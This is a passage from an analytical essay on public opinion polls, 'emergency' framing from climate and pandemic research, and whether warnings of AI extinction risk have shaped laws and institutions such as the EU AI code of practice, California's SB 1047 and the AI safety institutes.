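| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

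From the same survey, a campaigner could truthfully report that 63 percent of voters prefer a ban lasting until research proves more powerful systems safe, and an opponent that only 21 percent do. The way the options were described may also have helped the standards option win, because its description mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for illegal acts.

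The survey proposal closest to an emergency power was a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful systems, which 86 percent supported. But the question did not mention who could use the switch, on what evidence, or whether the owner could appeal. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. The interviews ended the day before the Commerce Department forced Fable off the market, so the answers cannot show whether voters would have approved of that order.

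Appeals to national security did not automatically raise support. Federal national-security testing of models was supported by 59 percent of respondents, while 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release. National-security testing had the support of 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats. The same people were asked about both proposals, but the proposals themselves were different, so the wording may not explain the 12-point gap between them.

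Most of the more drastic proposals in the polls would still go through ordinary procedure. For example, Common Dreams reports that more than two thirds of voters in one poll backed a proposal in Congress to pause AI development.

### Climate emergencies and the pandemic

Climate campaigners adopted the word "emergency" hoping to prompt faster action. In *The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability*, Patterson and colleagues (2021) reviewed social-science research on whether such language helps and found that its effects vary. Emergency language may move people to act or leave them feeling powerless, and it may bring more people into politics or hand decisions to a smaller group. Because the paper is a review rather than an experiment, it gives no single effect size.

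In an experiment published the same year, Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart showed Americans news posts that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The choice of term made no overall difference to people's engagement with the issue, and "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. But most Americans had heard about climate change for years, and many had fixed opinions. Opinions on AI are newer and may be easier to change.

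Research on the pandemic shows a stronger response. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed hundreds of thousands of people in fifteen countries during Covid-19. Many were willing to give up some civil liberties for better public health, and people more exposed to health risks were more willing than others. New information also changed their answers. Willingness fell as the pandemic continued and then levelled off. This is probably the closest evidence on whether the public would accept exceptional measures, but several differences make it a poor forecast for AI:

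- People could see the epidemic in hospitals, death counts and their own families. A future AI catastrophe exists only in forecasts, and experts disagree about those.
- Someone who gave up the freedom to travel could hope for fewer infections within weeks. A halt to AI training might prevent a disaster that nobody would ever know had been coming.
- Lockdowns restricted almost everyone, while most limits on AI would restrict a few companies. People may therefore accept limits on AI more readily, even without being very frightened.

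The first two differences suggest that the pandemic surveys overstate how much the public would give up over AI. The third applies mainly to controls on developers, since a surveillance system like Bostrom's Panopticon would restrict everyone. The decline in willingness is also a problem for anyone planning a halt that could last decades. Opinion could change quickly after an attack that shut down hospitals, because such an attack would resemble the pandemic much more than a warning about superintelligence does.

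### From a speech to a law

Some critics think warnings of extinction have already changed policy in ways that are hard to reverse. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) claim that the narrative of catastrophic AI is "materializing in policy decisions and creating political lock-in effects". They support this claim with a few examples in the introduction, while the review itself examines how academics argue about the risk.

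In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about "the risk of extinction from AI". The Commission had already proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and Parliament had voted in June 2023 to add rules for general-purpose models. Von der Leyen's endorsement is evidence that the warning had reached one of Europe's most powerful officials, but not that it changed the law.

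In October 2024, Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The final code, published in 2025, calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of them. Bengio and others who worry about that risk probably influenced the text. But the code is voluntary, and it fills in the details of the EU's AI Act, which elected politicians had already passed.

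Bareis and colleagues also cite California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft. The bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made developers liable for some harms. Warnings of existential risk may have helped put the subject on the legislature's agenda, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, so it is weak evidence of lock-in. California passed the milder SB 53 the following year.

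The weakest examples are the last ones, Elon Musk's alliance with President Trump and technology investors' ties to Vice President JD Vance. They show access to power, but Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers less than fifteen months after Biden introduced it. Marc Andreessen, one of the investors named, co-founded a firm that now funds a campaign for lighter rules.

The international AI safety institutes are better evidence that warnings affected policy. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing existential risk before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of such institutes, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. The arrival of ChatGPT had also alarmed governments for other reasons, so the warnings do not fully explain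 these policies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that growing concern makes a moratorium more likely, but accepts that concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy.

When a policy follows an emergency declaration, the declaration may not have caused it, as British climate policy shows. In October 2018 the government asked its climate advisers to consider a net-zero emissions target. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on May 1, 2019, in a vote that had no legal force, and the advisers published their recommendation the next day. By the end of June, Britain had a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050.

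The exceptional measures that US officials took over AI in 2025 and 2026 did not depend on public fear of extinction, because the officials cited other threats and used existing powers. For measures like these, the views of a small group of officials and advisers matter more than a national poll. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026) reported a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. That majority includes people who thought the risk just tolerable, so it did not necessarily favour slowing down. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a pause, supported the survey.
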